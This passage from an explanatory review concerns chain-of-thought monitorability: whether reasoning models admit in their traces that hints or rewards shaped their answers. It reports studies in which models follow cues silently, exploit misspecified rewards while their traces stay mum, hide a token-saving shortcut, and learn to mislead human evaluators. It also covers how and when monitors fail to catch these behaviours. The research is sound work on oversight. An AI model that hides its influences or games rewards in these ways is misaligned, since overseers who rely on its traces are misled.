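| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

These figures are averages over both models and over science, code and general-knowledge tests. The largest early gain came from instruction-following training, which Xiong and colleagues attribute to its strict constraints. A model that loses reward for missing a stated constraint does better if it keeps returning to the prompt, which is also where the hints appear in the evaluation. Among models without that training, however, scores on instruction-following benchmarks had a weak or negative correlation with monitorability. The correlation between general ability and monitorability changed sign between models and subjects.

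Another experiment shows that a slowing curve can start to rise again, so the slowdown was not caused by a fixed limit on what these models could disclose. Xiong and colleagues trained both models for 600 steps on everything except instruction following, then for 600 steps on instruction following alone. The 4-billion-parameter model reached a peak score of 0.639, compared with 0.542 for 800 steps on the first mixture alone. The smaller model peaked at 0.566, compared with 0.420. The two-stage runs were 400 steps longer, which may account for part of the difference. But continuing with the first mixture from step 300 to step 800 had added only 0.05 on average, so the change of data probably accounts for most of the difference.

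The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. After 400 steps of training on easy, medium or hard mathematics, the smaller model's average scores were 0.39, 0.36 and 0.21, respectively. On mathematics tests, it scored 0.06 after training on hard problems and 0.45 after training on easy ones. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model found too few correct solutions to hard problems for training to establish consistent patterns of reasoning. The side-effect account predicts the same result, because a habit that rarely leads to reward doesn't become more common, and neither do the mentions that go with it.

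Their results on length count against the simplest version of that account, in which more words automatically bring more mentions. Raising the limit on training responses from 4,096 tokens to 6,144 and then 8,192 reduced the average score from 0.36 to 0.34 and then 0.29, although accuracy improved slightly. The score fell most on code, from 0.47 to 0.30. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the longer limit encourages diffuse or redundant reasoning that is harder to monitor. However, these are single comparisons on one small model, and the first drop, of 0.02, could easily be noise.

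### Attention to the prompt and narrower sampling

Xiong and colleagues looked for internal changes that accompanied the gains. One was in attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it produces a new one. Checkpoints with higher monitorability tended to give more attention to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering, which is roughly what we would expect if they had a habit of rereading it.

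The same checkpoints tended to give less attention to the reasoning while answering. This makes the gain less reassuring, because a model could mention the hint in its trace while taking the answer more directly from the prompt. The mention would be accurate, but the rest of the trace might have little to do with the answer. Xiong and colleagues therefore warn of a "false sense of monitorability". They also altered the conclusion at the end of a trace and tested whether the final answer followed it. The results agreed well with monitorability in the larger model, but less consistently in the smaller one.

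If the gains come from closer attention to the prompt, they should not extend to influences that the prompt doesn't contain. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested such influences by rewarding models for something other than the stated task. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the reward went to outputs that exceeded it. In another, the prompt asked for a comparison of two equally good responses, and the reward favoured whichever came from Google's Gemini. In the third, the reward went to code that passed some tests and failed others. After training, three models with 20 to 120 billion parameters exploited these rewards in 87% of outputs on average, compared with 5% for copies trained on the correct reward.

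Monitorability stayed low throughout training, with a final average of 0.13 on much the same score that Xiong and colleagues used. The monitor flagged only 18% of the exploiting outputs. On the length task, the traces mostly discussed how to stay within the limit, even when the output was three times as long as allowed. The models learned to act on the reward whether or not the prompt described it, but they discussed it openly only after Yan and Hewitt added a description to the prompt during training. Monitorability then rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The early rise in acknowledgment of hints may therefore be weak evidence about influences that a model picks up from training itself.

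Xiong and colleagues also found a fall in entropy, a measure of how varied the model's next-token choices are. Lower entropy usually went with higher monitorability, with a correlation of about −0.82 for the smaller model on medical questions. They suggest that training narrows the model to fewer reasoning patterns, which are easier to monitor.

Narrowing alone can either raise or lower the acknowledgment rate. Suppose a model acknowledges the hint 70% of the time on 60 questions and 30% of the time on 40 others, for an average of 54%. If training makes it always do whatever it did most often on each question, the average rises to 60%. With the numbers of questions reversed, the average would fall from 46% to 40%. If narrowing is the main cause, the rate on individual questions should move toward 0% or 100%, which would be easy to test by sampling each question repeatedly.

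The evidence for both mechanisms is correlational. Attention, entropy and monitorability all change during training, so they could correlate across checkpoints even if none of them causes the others. An experiment that held entropy steady while the model learned would be more informative.

### Larger training runs and longer thinking

Xiong and colleagues studied small models, but the early rise also appears at much larger scale. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tracked monitorability during two of the company's frontier reinforcement learning runs, using 13 evaluations across 24 environments. Monitorability increased over the initial steps and then changed little. OpenAI cautions that these are only two runs and does not rule out a decline in much larger ones.

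OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. Some of its evaluations change the prompt, as hint tests do, and test whether the monitor can tell why the behaviour changed. Others test whether the monitor can tell which of several known methods the model used to solve a problem, or whether the model's output exploits a flaw in the scoring. A monitor can get credit for inferring an influence that the trace never acknowledges, for example from a thin argument for a surprising conclusion. Performance on the evaluations that don't resemble hint tests could also hide a change in how openly models acknowledge hints. OpenAI describes its models as very monitorable in general but reports very low monitorability on Scruples, a test of deference to a user's opinion in everyday moral disputes. Scruples is among the closest to the professor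 hint of the evaluations OpenAI describes.

Finished models that reasoned for longer also tended to be more monitorable. OpenAI compared models spanning two orders of magnitude of pretraining compute and found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could often match a larger one while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra compute this requires a monitorability tax. If outcome-based training lengthens traces during its early steps, this result suggests one way monitorability could rise at the same time.

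OpenAI's result doesn't directly conflict with the harmful effect of longer training limits, because OpenAI varied how long finished models reasoned, whereas Xiong and colleagues varied the limit on a small model's reasoning length during training. Extra reasoning on the same question can reveal more about an answer even if training with a higher limit encourages rambling. Neither result shows that length drives acknowledgment in particular. In Young's comparison of twelve finished models, trace length explained little of the difference in acknowledgment.

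OpenAI gives a further reason to expect monitorable traces. A chat model that reasons step by step has to follow the same rules of helpfulness and harmlessness in its reasoning as in the rest of its reply, whereas outcome-based training doesn't penalize the trace for breaking those rules. Acknowledgment might then rise early as the model gradually loses its caution, and stop rising when little caution is left. This explanation is harder to turn into a prediction, because something besides removing the penalty still has to make candid traces more common.

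### When only the denominator moves

The acknowledgment rate can also rise without the model disclosing the hint's influence in any more traces. Suppose a hint changes the model's answer on 100 questions, and the model acknowledges the hint on 20 of them. Training then stops the model from following the hint on 40 of the 80 questions where it hadn't acknowledged the hint. The same 20 acknowledgments are now out of 60 cases, so the rate rises from 20% to 33%.

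This rise happens only if a larger proportion of silent followers than open followers stop following the hint. If the proportions had been equal, 12 of the remaining 60 followers would acknowledge the hint, and the acknowledgment rate would still be 20%.

Xiong and colleagues found lower monitorability scores on harder questions, such as larger logic puzzles and graduate-level rather than college science. They suggest that a model may use a hint without saying so when it can't work out the answer. If so, training that makes some of those questions solvable would mostly remove cases of unacknowledged hint use.

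A model can also stop following hints without becoming less sensitive to them. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured how three small reasoning models responded to hints that a professor, a friend or a dog favoured an answer. They sampled each question hundreds of times with and without the hint. On average, a hint from a given source added about the same amount to the log-odds of the suggested option whether the model started with a 10% or a 90% chance of choosing it.

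For example, suppose a hint adds 2 to the log-odds of a wrong option. If the model would choose that option 30% of the time without the hint, it would choose it 76% of the time with the hint. If training reduces the rate without the hint to 10%, the rate with the hint falls to 45%. The hint then changes about 35 answers in every 100 instead of 46, though its effect on the log-odds is the same. It is unknown whether that effect stays constant through training, since Guo and colleagues had no intermediate checkpoints of these models.

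In a small artificial model tracked during training, rewards for following hints also changed the model's answers to questions without hints. This can affect the acknowledgment rate because if training makes the model choose B without a hint, a trace that follows a hint to B is no longer counted, even if its wording hasn't changed.

When the training questions themselves contain misleading hints, the reward can more directly reduce how often the model follows them. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) describes a training method that gives models partial solutions as hints. The paper attributes the limited harm from corrupted hints partly to the outcome reward.

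One result suggests that greater competence does little to reduce how often models follow simple hints. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compared results on all questions with those on only the questions the model could answer correctly by itself. The restriction cut the follow rate to about half for complex hints, which take work to use, but made almost no difference for simple ones. This comparison is between sets of questions rather than stages of training, but it makes a change in the denominator, the number of cases where the model follows the hint, a less likely explanation for a large rise in acknowledgment of hints that merely name an answer.

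Xiong and colleagues used a score that divides out coincidental matches, so it doesn't count them as failures to disclose. But the score also skips any question on which the hint didn't make the hinted answer more likely at that checkpoint. The set of scored questions can therefore change during training, and this could explain some of the early gain.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by reporting counts as well as rates. In the example above, the number of open followers stays at 20 while silent followers fall from 80 to 40. Under the side-effect account, the number of acknowledgments would rise on a fixed set of questions where the hint keeps changing the answer. If the number of silent followers halved, people reading the traces would be misled less often, but that would not mean the model had become more willing to name its influences.

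### What could end the rise

At least four things could stop acknowledgment from rising further, and each predicts a somewhat different curve.

| Cause | Expected curve | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| The side effect is exhausted | Rises with a useful habit and flattens when that habit is nearly universal | Training data that reward a different habit |
| A KL penalty balances the push | Approaches a steady level, which is higher when the penalty is weaker | A change in the penalty's weight |
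| Samples lose their variety | Freezes as entropy runs out, at a level that can differ between runs | Restored variety, which could move it up or down |
| Some influences never reach words | Approaches a ceiling that depends on the type of hint and is similar across training recipes | Little, short of making the influence pass through the trace |

The two-stage runs best fit the explanation that acknowledgment rises as a side effect of training and stops rising when that effect is exhausted. Monitorability was rising more slowly on one data mixture, then reached a higher peak after the switch to instruction-following data. This also shows that influences the model never puts into words were not yet the limit. The result is weaker evidence against a KL penalty as the limit, because new data can also change the reward's push and therefore the point at which the penalty balances it.

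Changing the penalty would be a more direct test, but it might also affect how varied the samples are. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) describes an argument that the penalty preserves entropy. Without the penalty, acknowledgment might have room to rise further, but the samples might sooner become too similar to learn from. Measuring entropy in the same runs would help separate these effects.

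Loss of variety is fairly common. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that entropy often fell rapidly during training, after which attempts became less varied and learning slowed. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) also attributes the levelling off of accuracy to this collapse. However, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy, so the problem is not inevitable.

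In most of Xiong and colleagues' runs, ability kept improving throughout training, so the models still had enough variety to learn from. If variety had run out completely, accuracy should have stopped improving at about the same time as acknowledgment. A narrower version of the explanation could still be true, because a model might try different solutions while treating hints the same way every time. Average entropy would not reveal that.

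Results from finished models give a rough upper limit on how often a model can't put an influence into words. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that in 11.8% of cases where a hint influenced the answer, neither the trace nor the final answer acknowledged it. If that count is right, these models were unable to state the influence in at most 11.8% of cases, since in some of those they may have been able to mention it but didn't. A stricter judge would count more cases as unacknowledged, which would raise the limit. Even so, if acknowledgment measured the same way stopped rising far below 88%, there would have to be another cause.

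OpenAI also found that follow-up questions can recover some omitted information. After models had answered, its researchers asked them questions such as whether they had used the hint meaningfully. This improved monitorability, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly. Most of the new information appeared in the follow-up reasoning rather than in the reply to the user. The hint was still in the context, so the models may sometimes have inferred its influence afterwards, as an outside reader could.

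## Pressure toward shorter traces

A sentence that acknowledges a hint takes up tokens and seldom helps the model answer correctly, so training that favours short traces could remove it. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties, which deduct reward for each token written, among the reasons to expect traces to become harder to monitor. Whether pressure toward shorter traces can explain the plateau depends on its source, because plain outcome-based training often makes traces longer.

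### What an outcome reward does to length

GRPO gives every token in a trace the same advantage. The original version also divides each trace's contribution to the update by its number of tokens, a step known as length normalisation. In the chemistry example, where five of the eight traces were right, the advantages were +0.375 for a right trace and −0.625 for a wrong one. Dividing by length gives these weights per token:

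| Trace | 200 tokens long | 1,000 tokens long |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.001875 | +0.000375 |
| Wrong | −0.003125 | −0.000625 |

Per token, a short answer gets five times as much reinforcement as a long one when it is right, and five times as much punishment when it is wrong. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and concluded that it favours short right answers and long wrong ones. They found the same division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older policy gradient method whose formula doesn't include it.

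In practice, traces often grow. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples, and its traces lengthened steadily during training. Liu and colleagues argue that the bias may have contributed to this growth, which many readers took as a sign that the model was learning to reason more carefully. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with a plain outcome reward. Traces grew as the reward improved, and under standard GRPO they kept growing after the improvement slowed. A corrected version, Dr. GRPO, restrained this growth and made wrong answers much shorter at test time. Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the group's standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length normalisation.

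*RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives separate evidence that wrong answers drive the growth in length. A simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise explains that GRPO tends to favour shorter responses if it trains only on right answers.

Length normalisation can also make the update treat traces that follow a hint openly differently from those that follow it silently, even though both earn the same reward. Suppose that a silent trace has 500 tokens and an acknowledgment adds 25. If the answer key in the chemistry example had given B, the hint would have been right and only the three B traces would have earned the reward, each with an advantage of 1 − 0.375, or +0.625. That is +0.00125 per token for the silent trace and +0.00119 for the open one, so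 the update reinforces the silent trace about 5% more per token. If the hint is wrong, both advantages are negative and the update penalises the open trace slightly less per token, so the normalisation works against acknowledgment only when following the hint earns the reward.

Outcome training may still shorten traces on questions that need little reasoning, and a hint that gives away the answer can reduce the reasoning a question needs. In the two frontier runs described in the previous section, average monitorability changed little after its initial rise. On some tasks, however, including graduate-level science questions with such a hint, traces reportedly became shorter and monitorability fell.

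### The price of an acknowledgment

A length penalty directly penalizes disclosure. With a penalty of 0.0005 per token, a 25-token acknowledgment lowers the reward by 0.0125. If the acknowledgment doesn't affect accuracy, R1 − R0 is −0.0125, and the odds formula for training with a KL penalty gives the rate at which acknowledgment would settle. With a KL weight of 0.04, the odds of acknowledgment are multiplied by exp(−0.0125/0.04), or about 0.73. A starting rate of 20% (odds of 0.25) would fall to about 15% (odds of 0.18).

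A small benefit from acknowledgment could offset this. With the 0.02 accuracy gain used earlier, the acknowledgment rate would settle at 23%, compared with 29% without a length penalty. A penalty of 0.0008 of reward per token would cancel the benefit.

These figures assume the silent trace is the open trace with one sentence removed. But a model that follows a hint silently may have to build an argument for the hinted answer, while one that follows it openly can write that the professor is probably right and stop. Suppose the silent trace takes 300 tokens and the open trace takes 60. The open trace then receives 0.12 more reward, which multiplies the odds of disclosure by about 20 and raises the disclosure rate from 20% to 83%. The same length penalty can therefore discourage or encourage disclosure, depending on what the model would write instead.

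The length penalty acts on these differences only if the training questions contain hints. Otherwise, its effect on acknowledgment must come from habits the model learned on questions without hints.

### Caps, targets and relative penalties

The reward lost for a longer trace also depends on how developers apply the pressure. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares three common methods. ThinkPrune cuts each response off at a fixed number of tokens and scores what remains. L1 puts a target length in the prompt and deducts reward from responses that are longer or shorter. Group length penalty compares each response with others to the same question. A right answer gains reward for being short relative to the group and loses reward for being long, while a wrong answer can only lose reward.

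| Source of pressure | Effect of adding 25 tokens to a right answer |
|---|---|
| Fixed penalty of 0.0005 per token | Costs 0.0125 |
| Cap | Costs nothing unless the response would pass the limit |
| Length target | Costs reward above the target and earns reward below it |
| Group length penalty | Costs 5% of the length reward's weight if responses span 500 tokens, or 25% if they span 100 |
| GRPO's length normalisation | Costs no reward, but weakens reinforcement per token by about 5% for a 500-token trace |

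A length cap gives a model that already writes short traces no incentive to drop an acknowledgment. A group length penalty keeps rewarding shorter traces however short they already are. As responses converge on a similar length, the range of lengths in the group shrinks and each extra token lowers the reward more.

A length penalty that distinguishes between right answers also affects training on questions the model has mastered. If all eight traces are right, a plain outcome reward gives no update, but with the penalty their rewards still differ, only because their lengths do. Standard GRPO magnifies these differences by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens and each token lowers the reward by 0.0005, rewards have a standard deviation of 0.05. The 25-token acknowledgment then lowers the trace's advantage by 0.25, ten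 times as much as in a group where half the answers are right. Pressure toward brevity could therefore grow late in training, as the model solves more questions.

### What happened when researchers rewarded brevity

Lewis-Lim and colleagues applied their three methods to Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think, using 2,223 competition mathematics problems. They then tested whether a monitor reading only the trace could tell when a cue had changed the answer. Some cues indicated what a user wanted to hear, either in a plain summary or through material such as emails and browsing history. Others added a sentence to a medical question, such as the claim that most of the doctor's colleagues favoured a particular wrong option. They used essentially the same score as Xiong and colleagues, which combines detecting influenced answers with avoiding false alarms.

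The training mostly preserved monitorability. Models acknowledged the cues about as often as before, even when their traces were much shorter, but monitorability could fall under very heavy compression. The size of the fall tracked how much a model's traces had shrunk relative to their original length rather than their absolute length, so one model could write longer traces than another and still be much less monitorable.

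This pattern makes sense if most of a trace is easier to cut than the acknowledgment. A model that shortens its traces from 3,000 tokens to 1,000 can drop repeated checks and abandoned attempts before it needs to cut the 25 tokens that mention a professor's opinion. The pressure to drop the acknowledgment grows once the text that was easier to cut is gone.

In a blog post, *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, Luc Feron and a co-author report that training with a length penalty increased the acknowledgment rate. They trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on about 2,400 mathematics problems, applying the penalty only to correct answers. They then gave the models 5,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with and without hints. The acknowledgment rate rose with stronger penalties and more training steps. Within the range they tested, it rose roughly linearly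 as the models' traces on a separate mathematics test became shorter.

The judge counted a trace as acknowledging the hint only if it gave the hint as a reason for the answer. An earlier study had instead searched traces for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", and concluded that length penalties reduced faithfulness. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* reports that a similar test for mentions reproduced the earlier results on all but one model checkpoint. When the judge required the trace to base its answer on the hint, acknowledgment rose with the length penalty on models from the earlier study. Reproducing the old figures also required varying the hint's position in the prompt, so the judge may not account for the whole disagreement.

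One possible explanation is that shorter traces leave out remarks that mention the hint without admitting reliance on it. If the model drops these remarks but keeps short statements of deference, mentions fall while admissions of reliance become more common. The post doesn't test this directly and reports finding no convincing explanation for the increase.

They ruled out one simple explanation, that training only makes the model write more short traces, which were already the most likely to acknowledge hints. They combined the original model's acknowledgment rate at each length with the trained model's distribution of lengths. For the strongest penalty, this left about 59% of the increase in acknowledgment unexplained. The trained model acknowledged hints more often even among traces of similar length.

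The model trained with a length penalty was also more likely to say yes when asked in a follow-up question whether the hint had been a significant input. This held even when the original model's trace replaced its own in the context, so having shorter traces there was not the only cause.

Differences in the amount of compression don't easily explain why the two studies' results differ. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* reports cutting Qwen3-4B's output to about 15% of its original length without the fall that Lewis-Lim and colleagues found under heavy compression. However, the studies used different cues and scores. Both also trained small models on ordinary mathematics, so the length penalty never directly discouraged acknowledging a hint. They show how learned brevity carries over to hinted questions, but a model that could earn reward by following hints during training might behave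 differently.

### What shorter traces leave out

Acknowledging an influence takes only one sentence, while the full reasoning behind an answer can take thousands of tokens. Shortening a trace could therefore leave the acknowledgment in place but make the rest less useful.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) penalised length while training a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on graduate-level science questions. A language model rated each trace from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage, meaning whether it included all the reasoning needed to reach the output. The score below is the geometric mean of the two ratings.

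| Test | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| Broad academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The score fell on every test and kept falling with more training. The largest drop, about 8%, was on questions similar to those used in training. These drops reflect losses in the visible steps of an argument and don't show whether the model would also stop mentioning a hint. A trace could score badly because it skips a calculation, yet still say that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

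Anwar and colleagues then trained the compressed model to write traces that were more informative about its outputs. On the science test, this recovered 56% of the average loss while preserving 80% of the token savings. Much of the loss therefore arose because the length penalty made the model cut useful material that it could have kept with few extra tokens.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured faithfulness in a way that doesn't depend on hints. They asked other language models to predict how the model would answer a related question, with and without its original trace. The score is the share of the remaining errors that the trace removes:

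faithfulness = (accuracy with trace − accuracy without trace) ÷ (1 − accuracy without trace)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the trace and 80% with it, the trace provides 0.10 of a possible 0.30 improvement, so the score is 33%. This score fell significantly in 11 of 15 combinations of model and training method. When Olmo3-7B-Think was trained with length targets, its traces became about 70% shorter and its score fell from 38.4% to around 21%. But the group length penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65% and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%.

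Most of the losses came from the models' answers becoming less consistent. A predictor can't reliably anticipate an answer that changes from one sample to the next, however good the trace is. Across the 15 combinations, the change in score correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency, but only at 0.46 with the change in trace length.

A trace can keep the same wording while becoming a poorer guide to behaviour, as in one example where a model predicted diabetes from patient records. The original Olmo model answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the others. In its traces, it gave glucose as the deciding factor. After training with a medium length target, it answered yes in about half of samples for patients with prediabetic levels and a quarter for those with normal levels. It still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk in its traces, but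 its answers no longer reliably followed glucose levels. The faithfulness score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. Checking only whether the trace mentioned glucose would have missed much of the change.

A length penalty can also create an influence that goes unmentioned in the trace. In one task from *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a model had to turn one method of a program into a separate function and return all the code. After training with the penalty, it often left out later methods that didn't need editing. A judge reading the traces could not detect this shortcut. The model's performance recovered when the code was reordered so that a later method did need a change. The model had learned to save tokens where this did little harm to the central task, but its traces did not disclose the strategy. This resembles Yan and Hewitt's finding that models seldom discuss incentives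 they pick up from training itself.

### Trace length and extra samples

Comparisons of finished models reveal little about length penalties. Young gives median trace lengths for his twelve models and finds no consistent relationship with acknowledgment. The three shortest and three longest were:

| Model | Median trace length in tokens | Acknowledgment rate, Sonnet judge |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 827 | 73.1% |
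| GPT-OSS-120B | 951 | 84.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 993 | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2,888 | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 3,290 | 81.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 3,818 | 56.9% |

Acknowledgment averages 66% in the short-trace models and 69% in the long-trace models, a negligible difference compared with the variation within each group. Length alone is therefore unlikely to determine acknowledgment. Length penalties could still have an effect, because models can write briefly for many reasons. If the damage depends on compression relative to a model's original length, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues found, comparing the absolute lengths of different models would not detect it.

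Within a single model, disclosure can even go with shorter traces. Young reports that in Anthropic's study, traces that failed to acknowledge the hint tended to be longer than those that did. This fits the idea that a model sometimes needs a long argument to justify the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. But harder questions could also produce both longer traces and fewer acknowledgments, so the finding doesn't show that shortening a trace would make it more likely to disclose the hint.

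Zaman and Srivastava attribute much of the missing acknowledgment of hints to "tight token limits", but their experiment doesn't test this. They decided against letting models write longer traces because a model may stop early anyway, and forcing it to continue could make its behaviour unnatural. Instead, they drew 128 samples for each question and kept those that gave the hinted answer. Their measure, faithful@k, is the chance that at least one of k such traces acknowledges the hint.

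For the professor hint, faithful@16 reached almost 90% for gemma-3-4b-it but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. A score near 90% is possible even if individual traces rarely acknowledge the hint. If each trace had a 13% chance of acknowledging it on every question, the chance of at least one acknowledgment in 16 independent traces would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. Sampling more traces made little difference for hints in metadata or for black squares marking an answer.

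The result still shows that gemma-3-4b-it could put the professor hint's influence into words on most questions, and that a single trace that doesn't mention the influence doesn't mean the model is unable to. However, a monitor usually sees only the trace that led to the answer, so a mention in one of the 15 others would not help. OpenAI's finding that longer thinking improves monitorability is more relevant to token budgets, though it covers more than hints.

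### When brevity could explain the plateau

A length penalty could stop acknowledgment of hints from rising by discouraging a habit that leads to it, such as rereading the question. Suppose that a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and that rereading takes 100 tokens, for which the penalty deducts 0.05. Early in training, rereading raises accuracy by 10 percentage points, so it becomes more common, and so do mentions of hints. As the model improves, the benefit might shrink to 5 points. Rereading then no longer increases reward overall, and acknowledgment stops rising even though many traces still include neither habit. If the benefit shrinks further, both should start to decline.

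This mechanism requires training that rewards brevity. Later accounts of Anthropic's curve don't mention whether its training included a length penalty. Xiong and colleagues used no length penalty, but monitorability still rose early and then slowed in most of their runs. Their 4,096-token cap could have put pressure on long traces, but raising it lowered monitorability in the model they tested. A shortage of tokens is therefore a poor explanation for the slowdown in those runs. It could still explain Anthropic's original plateau, depending on how the training rewarded length.

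## Habits from pretraining and chat training

A model learns how to write out solutions from its pretraining text and from the supervised and preference-based stages of chat training, before outcome-based training begins. Outcome-based training then samples from these habits and makes some of them more common. If a model rarely cites hints before outcome-based training, and citing them doesn't affect the reward, it may still rarely cite them afterward.

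This would explain the height of the plateau, which the other explanations mostly leave unexplained. Suppose two models go through identical outcome training, but one initially acknowledges 10% of the hints that change its answers and the other 50%. If acknowledging a hint doesn't affect the reward, they could level off 40 percentage points apart. In Bottman and Oblomkov's lottery experiment, the rate of valid evidence similarly stayed at its starting level when the reward didn't depend on it. The early rise needs another cause, since a habit that only persisted would keep the rate constant.

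### Where the habit could come from

Many of the texts that teach a model to solve problems are worked solutions. A textbook solution to the chemistry question would start from the reaction and end at C, without mentioning that its author had checked the answer key or asked a colleague, even if that had determined the answer. A model that imitates such texts may likewise learn to justify B with chemistry and leave out the professor. This is plausible but hard to check, because pretraining text also includes forum posts and conversations in which people openly defer to a teacher.

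Chat training could strengthen the habit. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models such as GPT-3.5 followed cues in the prompt and then justified their answers without mentioning the cues. According to *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), Turpin's paper was one of several to blame reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for such omissions. RLHF rewards responses that people like, usually as predicted by a reward model trained on human judgments. An explanation can earn reward by convincing the reader, even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer.

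*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) is an early comparison of the two kinds of reward. Models trained on an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators even when the answers were wrong. When the researchers rewarded the known correct answer, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On question answering, evaluators generally found the explanations unconvincing and marked themselves as unsure. The outcome reward therefore did little to make the explanations more convincing, which fits the idea that it leaves existing habits of explanation mostly unchanged.

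### Reasoning models compared with chat models

Chua and Evans ran a hint test on MMLU questions, using a judge that required the trace to describe the cue's effect on the answer and not merely repeat the cue. DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a Stanford professor's opinion in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same pretrained base. The gap was similar for other reasoning models, but it depended on the cue:

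| Cue | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| Black square beside an option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| Long argument for an option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| Answer inserted as the model's own | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

When the cue was a user asking "Are you sure?", all the models scored close to zero. Chua and Evans suggest that post-training may make some influences more acceptable to mention than others, so that models more readily admit deferring to a professor than giving way to a doubtful user. They add that this wouldn't explain why only the reasoning models improved.

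Reasoning models also wrote traces two to five times as long as the chat models' traces, so they might have mentioned cues more often only because they mentioned more of everything. Chua and Evans checked this with a score that also penalises claims of influence where the cue hadn't changed the answer, and the reasoning models still did better overall. Telling the chat models to include all relevant factors in their reasoning made no significant difference, so the lack of such an instruction doesn't fully explain why they left cues out.

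The comparison doesn't show which stage of training produced the gap. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, but everything after pretraining may differ. Outcome training could have raised R1's rate, or chat training could have lowered V3's while R1 kept the base model's higher rate. Chua and Evans offer reasons for both, including that naming a relevant factor may help a model answer correctly. They didn't measure the base model's rate, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

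Imitation alone can transfer much of the tendency to disclose influences on an answer, though not equally for every cue. DeepSeek trained a version of Llama-70B on examples written by R1, without reinforcement learning for reasoning. This model acknowledged the professor cue 48% of the time, while the original chat version almost never did. It acknowledged the black square only 9% of the time, compared with 25% for R1.

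### How reward models score an admission

Chua and Evans argue that reward models discourage acknowledgment of a hint's influence because they lack the information to verify it. A reward model receives the prompt and one response, but not the answer the model would have given without the hint. If the response attributes the choice of B to the professor, the reward model can't confirm this and may treat it as a hallucination. A smooth chemical argument for B wouldn't have this problem. People may also prefer a simple explanation to one that includes confusion and changes of mind. If so, a reward model trained on their preferences would learn to score the simple one higher.

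To test this, they sampled the reasoning models repeatedly on questions where a cue had changed the answer. This gave them pairs of responses with the same answer, one acknowledging the cue and the other not. They had no access to the reward models used to train these systems, so they asked GPT-4o to rate each response from 0 to 10 for how well it followed the user's instructions. The response without an acknowledgment scored higher in 63% (for Gemini's responses) to 71% (for QwQ's) of the comparisons that weren't ties.

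GPT-4o is only a stand-in, and its preference may have little to do with honesty. The response without an acknowledgment was the shorter one in 69% to 82% of pairs, depending on the model, so GPT-4o could have been rewarding brevity or tidiness. Some cues also came with an instruction not to be biased by them, which makes an admission look like disobedience, but the preference persisted for the professor and black square cues, which had no such instruction.

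Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, repeated the test with actual reward models. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct algebra problems and a "math book" containing the solution, and told the model not to use it. One reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored correct responses lower if they admitted using the book. The researchers then sampled 16 responses to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of all responses that acknowledged the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

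With 254 test problems, that fall is two or three responses. Some of the gain in accuracy would come from choosing better solutions, whether or not they relied on the book. In a second task, the model was told to avoid bias and filled in a pronoun for someone in a stereotyped profession. Selection raised the share of stereotyped answers from 56.7% to 72.4% and acknowledgments from 23.3% to 30.3%. Each figure grew by between a quarter and a third of its starting value, so there is little sign that selection favoured responses without acknowledgments, although Ferreira and colleagues emphasise that acknowledgments rose by fewer percentage points.

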